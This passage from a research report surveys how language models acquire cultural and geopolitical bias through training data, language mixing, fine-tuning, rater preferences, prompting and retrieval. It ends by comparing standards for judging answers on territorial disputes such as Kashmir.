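The 56 passes in the Swahili example are more than any of these optimal numbers. They might do less harm in a run of 500 billion tokens, which is much longer than the study's longest run of 65.5 billion. But the best number of passes falls as models get larger, and the largest model in the study had 805 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial chatbot.

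The researchers also fitted a formula for the declining value of repeated text. If a language has U tokens and the model sees them r times, they are worth about as much as

U × [1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))]

tokens of new text, where r₁ sets how slowly repetition loses its value. Suppose r₁ is 10. The 1 billion Swahili tokens would then be worth 3.6 billion after four passes, 9.5 billion after 20 and just under 11 billion after 56. However often the model saw them, they would never be worth more than 11 billion.

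Adding new text improves a model beyond what repetition alone can achieve. Even at the best level of repetition, Sedova and colleagues' models predicted German better when trained on more German documents. New text also matters for knowledge of a region, because if no Swahili page in the corpus describes a wedding in Zanzibar, repeating those pages will not teach the model about one.

Developers can get more text by loosening the quality filter. In an experiment with English web pages, Sedova and colleagues compared training on repeated copies of the top 1% of pages, as ranked by a quality classifier, with training on the larger group ranked just below them. After 30 billion tokens, the average prediction error ("loss") was 2.33 with the lower-ranked pages and 2.80 with the repeated ones. A developer short of Swahili text should therefore check the pages the filter removed before repeating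 the rest, especially since filters can discard good regional writing.

### How languages help or crowd out one another

Training a model on more languages can make it worse at each one, because the languages share its limited capacity. Researchers call this the "curse of multilinguality". But training on one language can also help a model learn another. For example, a model that has learned Spanish needs less text to learn Catalan.

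In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in 774 training runs. In one set of tests, they trained models on equal amounts of two languages and measured how much text each bilingual model needed to match a model trained on one language. A pair scored 0 if the bilingual model needed exactly twice as much text, meaning the second language neither helped nor hurt, and below 0 if it needed more. The average was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't, so most pairs interfered with each other somewhat. English was still among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages.

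A developer can add languages without losing quality by training a large enough model on enough text. Longpre and colleagues estimate that a model serving four times as many languages needs 2.74 times as much text in total and 1.4 times as many parameters. Each language needs about 32% less text than before, because the model also learns from text in the other languages.

Foroutan and colleagues found no significant curse of multilinguality when they increased the number of languages from 25 to 400 in a model with 3 billion parameters. English made up 40% of the training text throughout, and its loss barely changed. That fixed share may explain why the result differs from *ATLAS*, where all languages had equal shares and each new one reduced the others'. But English scored about seven points lower on benchmarks when the other languages' shares were flattened with a temperature of 3.3 than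 when they kept their natural proportions. Flattening may therefore harm English in ways that the loss figures don't capture.

The same researchers found that English harmed a model's performance in other languages mainly by replacing text in those languages. With a fixed total of 100 billion tokens, performance in the other languages began to fall once English exceeded about 40%. But when the researchers kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, English could reach 60% of the total without lowering performance in the others.

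Training a model on one language to improve its performance in a related one can also introduce slant. In Foroutan and colleagues' tests on Slavic languages, a combination of English and Russian gave the best results as measured by loss. But loss measures only how well a model predicts text, regardless of what the text says. A model that learns Belarusian grammar with the help of Russian pages may also learn the Russian government's account of the war in Ukraine from them.

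### Sources of new text

*CultureMINE* found that researchers build cultural datasets from sources including social media, children's books, school exams and the work of native speakers. Most of these datasets are far too small for pretraining, which needs billions of words. The table compares a developer's main options. Its entries are general judgements because costs differ widely between countries and languages.

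| Source | Cost | Coverage | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider web crawls | Low | Whatever people publish openly online | Spam, poor translations, propaganda |
| Licensed newspapers and books | High, with a separate deal for each publisher | Edited writing, often centred on cities and national politics | The views of a few owners or a government |
| Digitised archives | High, because of scanning and correction | Local history and older customs | Scanning errors, outdated or colonial views |
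| Speech transcripts | Moderate | Dialects, and languages that people speak more than they write | Transcription errors, loss of privacy |
| Local contributors | High per word | Subjects that nobody has written about online | Too little text, a narrow group of writers |
| Machine translation | Low | The places the original text was about | Translation errors, foreign assumptions |

A wider crawl, the obvious first step, may bring in little local writing. Bergmanis and colleagues checked the 300 most common websites in each language of their raw data and found low-quality machine translations among them. A page in Latvian, for example, may be a translated advertisement for an American product.

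Archives and recorded speech can supply text that the web lacks. For example, a radio station's recordings of phone-in programmes might contain decades of talk about farming, marriage and local elections in a language that its speakers rarely write. However, automatic transcription works worst in languages with little recorded speech to train on. An archive can also be misleading if the only written description of a ceremony is by a colonial officer who disapproved of it.

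The Aya project asked volunteers to write questions and answers in their own languages. According to Sahu and colleagues, the dataset covers more than 60 languages and has about 204,000 items. It is meant for post-training and would add little to a pretraining corpus. If the average item had 200 tokens, the dataset would have about 41 million tokens, equal to 4% of the Swahili text in the earlier example.

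Machine translation can produce far more text than volunteers can. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) cites studies of Arabic and Indian languages in which models trained on machine-translated text did as well on benchmarks as models trained on native text. These results support using translated text to teach language skills, but it adds no information about the region where people speak the language.

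### Consent and community control

Most people whose writing ends up in a training corpus never agreed to its use. As Bergmanis and colleagues explain, EU copyright law allows companies to copy web text for training unless the rights holder has opted out in a machine-readable form. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. Tilde did not crawl the web itself and relied on the organisations that compiled its datasets to have checked for opt-outs.

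An opt-out protects the owner of a text, who may not be the person or community it describes. For example, if a visitor posts a recording of a mourning song that a community performs only at funerals, the visitor can opt out but the community cannot.

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) suggests that local universities and civil-society groups could look after small collections of cultural material. The community would decide what to record and on what terms outsiders could use it, and could refuse altogether. It stresses that this arrangement should give communities power over how models portray them, instead of supplying AI companies with free labour.

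Such control is most useful before training, because deleting a text from a corpus does not remove what a model has already learned from it. This control could also make a corpus less balanced if community groups restrict access to their texts while a government offers all its publications freely.

### Models built for a region

TildeOpen, the Latvian model for 34 European languages, shows what a different mix of text can achieve. The table compares its mix with that of EuroLLM, another European model, using the shares that Bergmanis and colleagues report. The comparison is rough because EuroLLM's shares add up to 100% without a separate entry for code.

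| Training text | EuroLLM | TildeOpen |
|---|---|---|
| English | 50% | 20% |
| German, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese | 27% | 24% |
| Russian and Turkish (for EuroLLM, also Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi) | 14% | 6% |
| All other European languages | 9% | 32% |
| Code, mathematics and paired translations | not listed | 18% |

Tilde repeated the text of smaller languages up to about 2.5 times. This brought eight of them, including Estonian and Lithuanian, to 26.1 billion tokens each, the same as Swedish. Latvian, with 9.8 billion tokens of original text, reached only 22.9 billion, and Maltese went from 0.5 to 1.1 billion. Tilde also gave the languages roughly equal shares at the beginning and end of training, and shares closer to their natural distribution in between.

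The next table gives average scores across languages, in per cent. ALIA is a Spanish-built multilingual model, and Gemma 2 is Google's.

| Test | TildeOpen | EuroLLM | ALIA | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones | 99.0 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 95.7 |
| Reading comprehension | 84.7 | 82.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Translated American questions (ARC) | 65.3 | 65.6 | 65.9 | 72.4 |
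| Translated American questions (MMLU) | 59.9 | 59.3 | 60.7 | 69.3 |
| National school exams in the original languages | 66.6 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 71.2 |

TildeOpen did best on language. In a small test, professional editors found fewer than one error per 100 words of its Latvian writing, compared with about three for EuroLLM and almost ten for Gemma 2. Gemma 2 was well ahead on knowledge, even on the European school exams. TildeOpen beat the other two European models on those exams, which could reflect better local knowledge or simply a better understanding of the questions. Bergmanis and colleagues did not test cultural values.

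Tilde credits its sampling method for the gains in language, but the models it compares also differ in size, training text and amount of training. Foroutan and colleagues found that introducing languages in stages made no difference to the final loss for languages other than English. Tilde's schedule changes the languages' shares instead of holding some languages back, but the result is still a reason to test the schedule separately from the mix of languages.

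In Latin America, developers have started from existing models. Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, describe Latam-GPT as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, further pretrained on 300 billion tokens of Spanish, Portuguese and English text, much of it obtained directly from countries in the region. They have not yet published its scores on LatamQA, their test of more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions about 20 Latin American countries.

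PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, scored 82.0% on the Spanish-language questions about Latin America, close to the general models GPT-4.1-mini (81.5%) and Mistral-medium (83.9%). A breakdown for Chile alone would be a fairer test of a Chilean model. Every model, including PatagonIA (86.9%), did better on a similar set of questions about Spain. Those questions may have been easier, but the result fits the pattern in training text, which covers Spain far more than its population would suggest.

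### Local language without local culture

Agarwal and colleagues compared six of India's many regional models with six general ones, using 94 survey questions on which Indians and Americans tend to disagree. Three of the Indian models leaned towards the American answers, and the other three were roughly neutral.

Matching national opinion is a doubtful goal here too. In the survey data, 53% of Indians said military rule would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 17% of Americans. Sarvam-M, one of the Indian models, almost always answered "very bad", which counts against it in the study.

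Questions about customs avoid this difficulty, but regional training did not reliably help there either. On 46 questions about India, Sarvam-M scored 79%, while the Mistral model it was built from scored 81%. Gajendra scored 45%, compared with 57% for its base model, and Aryabhatta scored 53%, compared with 50% for its base model. A difference of two or three points is about one question, so only Gajendra's drop is large.

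The researchers also asked 115 Indian participants to write short texts, some with suggestions from Sarvam-M or GPT-4o. When the subject was a favourite food or public figure, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, such as pizza and Oprah Winfrey. It suggested a barbecue to a participant writing about India's Independence Day. Telling the model that the user was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian, but the descriptions were still clichés, such as "spices that tell a story".

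Several of the Indian models were general models trained further on instructions machine-translated from English, so they had learned to discuss foreign content in Hindi. The results are therefore strong evidence against this inexpensive way of building regional models, but weaker evidence against adding local text. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the solution is much more text by local people, particularly in pretraining, but they did not train a model to test this. However, Krutrim-2, which an Indian company appears to have pretrained from scratch, also leaned towards American opinion.

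Models that are better at a language do not necessarily match local values more closely either. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese to imagine how a group of people would respond to various topics. They compared the share of responses in favour of each topic with surveys from countries where the language is spoken.

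Google's Gemma models with better language skills matched local values more closely in all four languages. Among three OpenAI models, up to GPT-4o, this pattern was clear only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched local values less well. The study concludes that the relationship is inconsistent, although Sahu and colleagues cite it as finding no correlation. How consistently a model answered a repeated question predicted the match better than its language skills did.

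### More text on one side of a dispute

Adding regional text can make a model's answers on a contested dispute less balanced, because the two sides rarely have equal amounts of text. Suppose a corpus has 4,000 pages supporting country A's claim to an island and 2,000 supporting country B's. The developer then adds everything available from both countries. A has digitised its newspapers and B has not, so A gains 8,000 pages and B gains 500. Both countries now have better coverage, but A's share of the pages has risen from 67% to 83%.

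Equal amounts of text in each language would not solve this. A developer could balance Spanish and Arabic and still have hundreds of Spanish articles about Ceuta but only a handful of Moroccan ones, since most Arabic text comes from other countries and covers other subjects. Reweighting cannot add a missing side's views either, because it only repeats pages already in the corpus.

Adding text can also make a model's answers differ more between languages. In an experiment by Waight and colleagues, even ordinary Chinese web pages made a model more favourable to China. More Greek and Turkish text might improve a model's knowledge of both countries but also make its answers about the Aegean islands differ more between the two languages.

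A developer can check for this problem before training by counting the pages about a dispute separately from the rest of the new text. The count should record who published each page and which claim it supports, and it should include pages from countries with no stake in the dispute. If nearly all the new pages support one claim, the developer could look for more pages from the other side or leave out some of those pages, while keeping the new text about food, schools and local history.

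## Reducing bias after pretraining

Pretraining a large model again is expensive, so most developers try to correct an existing one. They can train it further on example answers, train it on people's ratings, add instructions to the prompt, or give it relevant documents before it answers. *CultureMINE* found more than 70 papers that use prompts in some way. Among training methods, further training on example answers was by far the most common.

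### Fine-tuning on cultural examples

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Sahu and colleagues used their cultural tags to fine-tune Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. They translated 50,000 English instructions into 66 other languages, which gave them 3.1 million examples, about 15% of them tagged as cultural.

In the first of two experiments, they further trained Tiny Aya Global, a version that had already been post-trained, on the cultural examples only. In the second, they trained the base model on all 3.1 million examples, once with the tags written into the text as "markers" and once without. The table gives the starting scores in per cent and the changes in percentage points.

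| Test | Tiny Aya Global | Change after cultural examples only | Base model trained on all examples | Change with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd (etiquette) | 70.8 | +0.2 | 65.4 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD (everyday knowledge) | 32.8 | −0.8 | 30.0 | −1.0 |
| BBQ (stereotypes) | 67.0 | 0.0 | 41.3 | +6.0 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 60.1 | −5.0 | 55.1 | 0.0 |
| Global MMLU (school and university subjects) | 53.5 | −1.6 | 44.9 | +2.3 |

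Training the model on the cultural examples alone barely changed its cultural scores and lowered its mathematics score by five points. Models tend to lose skills they are no longer trained on, and the cultural examples probably contained much less mathematics than the full set.

The markers are labels for each example's type of culture, place, subject, task and language. A question about what gift to bring to a wedding in Egypt might carry labels for social behaviour, Egypt and conversation. The researchers put the labels at the end of the question and again at the start of the answer. They deleted all the labels from half of the questions, and about half of the labels from each example at random, so the model had to learn to work out missing labels from the question. When a user asks about an Egyptian wedding, the model can label the question first and then draw on what it learned from examples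 with the same labels.

Markers can help a model use what it learned in training, but they don't add facts, which may be why the BLEnD score did not improve. The experiment also can't show which kinds of markers helped, because the researchers added them all at once.

The two experiments started from different models, so the +8.0 and the +0.2 are not a direct comparison of methods. The model with markers scored 73.4% on NormAd, ahead of Tiny Aya Global, but 47.3% on BBQ, far behind it. Sahu and colleagues note that earlier studies had more success with examples collected specifically to teach culture than with examples filtered from a general dataset.

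### When a correction moves the bias elsewhere

Czolgowski and Iyasele compared Gemma, Bielik and Qwen with survey answers on the importance of God, and also tried to correct Bielik and Qwen. They could not fine-tune Gemma because the software they ran it on gave no access to its weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

They used a cheap method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the corrected table is

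W + sBA,

where B and A are two much narrower tables and s is a fixed scale, here 2. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, B and A together have about 131,000 numbers to train at the study's settings, instead of 16.8 million. Training took less than 15 minutes for each model.

For each model, the researchers picked the five personas whose answers were reliably furthest from those of real people. Bielik's five were all American and Qwen's were all Chinese. They trained the models on these groups' answers to at least 200 other survey questions on subjects such as politics and family, leaving out everything about religion. Then they asked all 63 personas about God again.

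After the training, Bielik's average distance from the survey answers fell by 16.8% for the five American personas and by 10.4% for the Slovak ones. It rose by 50.2% for the Chinese personas, increasing for 20 of the 23. The five personas with the largest distances were all American before the training and all Chinese people aged 50 or over afterwards.

The likely reason is that Bielik had learned to give higher answers for everyone. This helped with Americans and Slovaks, whose average answers are 6.7 and 6.4, but not with Chinese people, whose average is 2.8. Across the 58 personas the researchers had not targeted, the average change was small and not statistically significant, so a developer who looked only at that average would have missed the damage.

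With Qwen, the training failed even for the personas it targeted, whose average distance rose by 13.9%. The distance rose by 27.6% for the other Chinese personas and fell by 13.5% for the American ones. The researchers suspect that Qwen was too small to learn the pattern or that its earlier post-training made it hard to change. The training data also had a weakness. Each example gave only a group's most common answer, which teaches a model to repeat that answer even though people within real groups disagree.

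A developer could keep the corrections for different countries separate. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents CultureManager, a system that trains a LoRA adapter for each country. The model identifies which culture a request relates to and activates the matching adapter, or none.

On true-or-false questions from CulturalBench, CultureManager improved a small Qwen model's scores for all five countries tested, for example from 38 to 61 out of 100 for South Korea and from 48 to 57 for Turkey. The gains can't be attributed entirely to separating the cultures, because CultureManager also wrote new training examples from web searches. With one of the other methods in the study, a single model trained on all five countries together did better than separate models on China, Spain and Turkey, and worse on Germany and South Korea. CultureManager also has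 to infer the culture from the text, which will be hard if someone in Lagos writes in standard English.

### Ratings from many countries

Developers also train models on ratings. In the usual method, people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

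1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that get high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from how it answered before.

Suppose people who have lost a relative ask a chatbot for comfort. Of the raters, 70% prefer a secular answer and 30% prefer one that draws on religious faith. A reward model that fits these choices will score the secular answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the chatbot began by giving both answers equally often, the best it can do under a penalty of strength β is to give them in the ratio

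e^(0.85/β) to 1.

With β at 1, the model gives the secular answer 70% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer it. With β at 0.2, which weakens the penalty, the model gives the secular answer about 99% of the time, so the religious minority almost never gets the answer it prefers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of research on combining people's preferences, calls this "preference collapse".

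Pairwise choices also don't record why a rater preferred an answer or how strongly, as *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out. Seven raters with a mild preference therefore outweigh three who find the winning answer offensive. Picking one winner can also discard answers that most people would accept. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a small study with 20 participants in Malaysia, 79% of 107 prompts had more than one answer that a majority of raters found acceptable.

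*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) examines how much the choice of raters matters. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held about 8,000 conversations with 21 models, often on controversial subjects, and rated the answers from "terrible" to "perfect". The ranking of models changed with the participants' region. One small Llama model fell seven places when only ratings by participants from Asia were counted, and a small Mistral model rose seven places when only ratings by participants from Africa were counted.

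The researchers then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. When only men chose, the result tended to be worse for everyone else. In one US comparison, 100 white participants seemed to choose a better model for the whole population than a representative group did, but their choice was worse for people who were not white. Here too, a better average can hide a loss for a minority. No model satisfied a majority, and even the best had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite among the few they saw.

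PRISM measures which finished models people like, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained a model on these ratings. The participants all spoke English and worked through an online platform, and the models date from 2023. The regional rankings also come from few countries and few people, and PRISM found that samples of 100 people were noisy.

Recruiting raters from more countries helps little if the answers they choose between are all alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for Meta. Participants chose between answers written to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or individual freedom. Preferences varied widely within every country, but 21 models mostly gave secular answers that favoured self-expression. The range of the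 models' English answers covered the preferences of only 41% of participants. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional answers.

Raters providing training data typically choose from at most four answers. When the researchers had models write four answers independently, only 15% of the sets included a traditional one. When they asked a single model for four answers reflecting "diverse values", the share rose to 60%.

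When models were fine-tuned towards a particular value, such as tradition, training on ordinary sets of answers had almost no effect, but after training on the varied sets, the fine-tuned model's answers beat the original model's about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both picked the preferred answers for training and judged the results, so the experiment shows that varied answers make a preference learnable, but not that real users would like the resulting models.

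Meta used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where raters disagree. But the dataset has no raters from Africa, East Asia or the Middle East, and a single reward model trained on all the ratings will still favour the majority's preferences.

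Alternatively, developers can group raters by background or by the pattern of their choices and train a separate reward model for each group. A chatbot could then give a religious mourner and a secular one different answers. This would require identifying each user's group, and a guess based on a name or a language could easily be wrong.

### Naming a country in the prompt

The easiest correction is to tell the model where the user is. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 9,261 everyday situations in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present. In Indonesia, according to the study's source, the host should put it aside and open it later.

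When the prompt named no country, three open models' free-form answers matched the documented custom between 40% and 52% of the time. Naming the country raised the match rate by 14.5 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 22.8 for Gemma 3 12B and 22.6 for Qwen 3.5 27B. The models did better on five English-speaking countries than on the rest, but naming the country narrowed that gap from 22 to 26 points to between 7 and 9.

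The gains were smaller, 6 to 11 points, when models chose between two options. A multiple-choice test would therefore understate how much naming the country helps in conversation. The study treats one documented custom as correct for a whole country, so a model also gets credit for applying it to a family that doesn't follow it.

Naming a country in the prompt has mixed results on survey questions. According to Czolgowski and Iyasele, Tao and colleagues found that it brought later GPT models closer to the survey answers of 71% to 81% of countries but did not help for the others. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, got similar benefits on five open models by starting each question with a sentence such as "You are a citizen of [country]." They also used a program to search for wording that brought the answers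 closer to the survey results, and its prompts beat the handwritten sentence in most settings. A prompt chosen this way may fit the survey's ten questions without improving advice about work or family.

Longer cultural instructions can lower a model's scores. In the CultureManager study, a prompt based on ideas from anthropology raised a Llama model's score for detecting offensive Arabic from 39 to 76. On CulturalBench, the same kind of prompt lowered a Qwen model's scores for four of the five countries, with Turkey's falling from 48 to 28. Because the two tests used different models, the results don't show whether the task or the model caused the difference.

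A country's name can also influence answers where it should make no difference. *CoCoA* (2026) tested models on filling in a missing word in a sentence after a prompt had given them a cultural identity. The prompts pushed models towards local names and foods even when nothing in the sentence called for them. For example, a model told that a user is Indian may suggest dal every time the user asks for a quick dinner, even though the user may want pasta.

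Asking a model to answer as a person from a particular country carries a greater risk of stereotyping. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) asked four models to answer as people of 110 nationalities and name the emotion they would feel in various situations. When the situation was a big fight with their parents, Google's Gemma 2 answered "anger" as an American and "sadness" as a Zambian. The models' answers often differed from those of real people, especially for negative emotions.

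*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that the words models used distinctively for an Asian woman included "petite", "delicate" and "heritage". Presenting the persona's details as an interview reduced such stereotypes. For most advice, a developer can avoid role play by stating the user's location, so that the model answers someone in Zambia instead of pretending to be Zambian.

Instructions do less to reduce slant on disputes, at least when they are vague. Telling models to be unbiased had little effect in tests by Salnikov and colleagues.

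Researchers can also steer a model by changing its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. They run the model on pairs of prompts with and without cultural context, then add the average difference to the activations when the model answers new questions. In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025), steering towards local answers raised a model's BLEnd score by 1.22 points, to 48.12%, and lowered its Global MMLU score by 0.14. The gain is small, but it suggests the model had some local knowledge it wasn't using. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a steering adjustment for one culture also worked on other tasks, while a single adjustment meant for all cultures worked less well.

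### Giving the model documents to read

Retrieval can supply facts that a model never learned, such as the date of a village festival. For contested disputes, its effect on bias depends on whose documents the search finds.

The state-media experiment in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* used the BorderLines questions and varied the articles' language and source. The articles were either in English, and so aimed largely at foreigners, or in the countries' own languages. They came either from the country whose language matched the question or from a pool of all the claimants' outlets. With four models, this made 16 settings.

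Compared with no retrieval, retrieving state media lowered agreement with the knowledge base in eight settings, raised it in two and made little difference in six. Retrieving Wikipedia articles raised agreement in seven of eight settings and made no difference in the other. This comparison favours Wikipedia because the reference answers also come from Wikipedia, so a model that repeats the retrieved article will score well even if the article is unfair to one side.

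One-sided English articles increased the differences between answers in different languages the most. With Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, they pushed the BorderLines bias score above 100%, meaning the models named the controlling country more than twice as often in that country's language as in its rivals'. The English articles may argue more strongly than the domestic ones, or claims in English may influence the models more. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

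Pooling the claimants' articles made answers more consistent across languages but gave the lowest agreement with the knowledge base. The answers are more consistent partly because the model draws on the same articles in every language. If most of the articles about an island come from a country that claims it but doesn't control it, a model may name that country in every language.

Such a pool can be very unbalanced, as it is with English articles from Russia and Ukraine. A developer could instead retrieve the same number of articles from each claimant, add some from countries with no stake in the dispute, and tell the model who published each one.

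The other two models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so all four date from 2024. The researchers chose them to match an earlier study and left newer models for later work. Newer models may be better at weighing sources, and the counts could be quite different.

At least one newer model can still be misled about everyday customs, though. Arif and colleagues gave their three models false statements about a country, such as that Indonesians open presents immediately. The share of answers that matched the documented custom fell to 18% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 43% for Qwen 3.5, a 2026 model. All three did worse than when they were given no information about the country. The false statements were in the prompt, but a retrieved web page could contain the same mistake.

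The models still contained the correct information. When the researchers blocked Llama from using the false statement while it answered, 58% of its answers matched the custom, about the same as when the prompt contained only the country's name. Fine-tuning on examples with false statements raised the three models' scores on such prompts to 85–93%, even for countries left out of the training. It also made the models slightly worse at following true statements. A model trained this way might also ignore a user who correctly explains that her family opens presents at once.

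### Retesting after a correction

Any of these corrections can move a bias to another country, language or task, so a developer needs to test more than the problem they set out to fix. Czolgowski and Iyasele recommend finding the groups the model serves worst, correcting the model for them, and then checking every group separately. The procedure below extends their approach to languages and tasks.

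1. Before changing anything, test the model on the target country, on similar countries and on very different ones. Include several languages and some unrelated tasks, such as mathematics. Decide how large a loss would be unacceptable.
2. Keep the test questions out of the training data, and don't use them to choose a prompt.
3. Make the correction, run the same tests several times, and compare the scores for each country, language and task separately.
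4. Repeat any test that shows a loss, using new questions. Among 100 comparisons, about five will pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance, even if nothing has changed.

Countries whose answers differ greatly from American ones matter because they may be the worst affected. With Bielik, the damage tended to be greater the further a country's average answer was from the American one.

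The next table shows how this could work for a model fine-tuned on Indonesian customs. The scores are invented percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian customs, in Indonesian | 52 | 64 |
| Indonesian customs, in English | 60 | 66 |
| Malaysian customs, in Malay | 58 | 61 |
| Vietnamese customs, in Vietnamese | 57 | 48 |
| Mathematics, in English | 80 | 79 |

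The average rises from 61.4 to 63.6, but the model becomes much worse for Vietnamese users. If new questions confirm this decline, the developer could add Vietnamese examples to the training data or apply the correction only to questions about Indonesia, then rerun all the tests.

For contested disputes, the developer should also record which side each answer favours, because a correction can remove differences between languages by making every answer favour the same side.

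## Choosing what counts as an unbiased answer

Even if a model gives the same answer in every language, its developer still has to decide what that answer should be. Every test of bias includes such a decision. Li and colleagues scored answers about territory against a Wikipedia list, Tao and colleagues compared values with national surveys, and Chupilkin measured agreement from a midpoint of zero. Remedies also require decisions, such as what counts as propaganda to delete or which raters to hire. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged when it published its own test that political bias has no agreed definition.

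### Eight possible standards

The table gives the best case for and against the main candidates in a dispute over territory.

| Standard | Best case for it | Best case against it |
|---|---|---|
| International law and UN resolutions | States accepted the rules in advance, and the texts are public | Courts have ruled on few disputes, and each side cites different texts |
| Recognition by most states | Anyone can count it | Governments often grant recognition to please an ally |
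| Control on the ground | Anyone can check it, and a traveller needs to know whose visa to get | It rewards conquest |
| An encyclopedia's wording | It covers hundreds of disputes, and editors argue in public | Most editors may come from one side |
| Views of the population concerned | These people live with the result | Someone must decide whether refugees and settlers count, and people under military rule may not answer freely |
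| Law of the user's country | The service stays legal | Neighbours get opposite answers, and governments can dictate them |
| A fair account of all claims | Users can judge for themselves | Someone must decide which claims deserve space |
| Declining to judge | The model lends its authority to nobody | The user learns nothing |

Choosing a standard can mean taking a side. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Russian media emphasise who controls territory, while Ukrainian media emphasise internationally recognised borders. A test that scores answers by control therefore uses the measure that Russia prefers. Governments also change standards to suit the case. Russia defends Serbia's recognised borders against Kosovo's independence but not Ukraine's against its own annexations, and the United States recognises Kosovo while defending Ukraine's borders. A developer who chose a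 new standard for each dispute could justify almost any set of answers, so it is safer to choose a single standard before seeing whom it favours.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* uses Wikipedia as its standard and calls agreement with it "factuality". Some of the answers the paper counts as errors might be correct under a standard based on recognition instead of control. It also notes that all Wikipedia articles follow one neutrality policy, so Wikipedia counts as a single source however many people write it.

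Declining to judge has a similar problem, because people disagree about whether a polite non-answer is fair. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 regraded some of the replies Claude had scored for even-handedness. The two judges differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

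### Three answers about Kashmir

In October 1947, the ruler of Jammu and Kashmir, a mostly Muslim state, joined it to India after fighters from Pakistan invaded. In 1948, the UN Security Council called for those fighters to withdraw and for the state's people to vote on joining India or Pakistan. The vote never took place. India now governs Jammu, the Kashmir Valley and most of Ladakh. Pakistan governs areas to the west and north, and China governs Aksai Chin in the east. India claims the whole region, and Pakistan still calls for the vote.

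Suppose someone asks a chatbot which country Kashmir belongs to. Here are three answers it might give.

- **India answer:** Kashmir belongs to India, which it joined in 1947.
- **Control answer:** India, Pakistan and China each govern part of Kashmir.
- **Vote answer:** Kashmir belongs to neither India nor Pakistan until its people vote, as the UN called for in 1948.

In the next table, an answer gets 2 points if it includes what the standard requires, 1 if it leaves this out without contradicting it, and 0 if it contradicts it. Where the standard is the law of the user's country, the scores are for a user in Delhi.

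| Standard | India answer | Control answer | Vote answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control on the ground | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| UN resolutions | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Law of the user's country | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A fair account of all claims | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each answer comes first under at least one standard. The control answer has the highest total, 5 points, but largely because it avoids the question of whom Kashmir belongs to. The total also weights the four standards equally, which few people on either side would accept.

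A longer answer could score higher by describing who governs each part, India's argument based on the 1947 accession, Pakistan's argument based on the UN resolution, and some Kashmiris' wish for independence, which the UN's vote would not have offered. This answer would get 2 points under every standard except the law of the user's country, where it would get 0 because it treats Kashmir's status as open. Adding detail can satisfy several standards at once, but not one that requires the model to endorse a side.

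People could also dispute the scores. India argues that Pakistan never withdrew its forces, although the UN had asked it to, and that the two countries agreed in 1972 to settle their differences between themselves. A judge who found this convincing would give the vote answer fewer points under the UN standard.

### False balance

Evidence can settle some parts of the Kashmir dispute, such as whether the vote the UN called for took place and which country's police patrol Srinagar. If an Indian and a Pakistani textbook disagree about such a fact, a model should say which one is correct. Other parts are about rights, and more documents will not settle whether a ruler's signature could bind millions of people who had no say in it.

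False balance means presenting a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as equals. A model would do this if it answered "some say the vote took place and others say it did not". The opposite mistake is to treat a question about who is in the right as though the evidence had settled it, as the India answer does.

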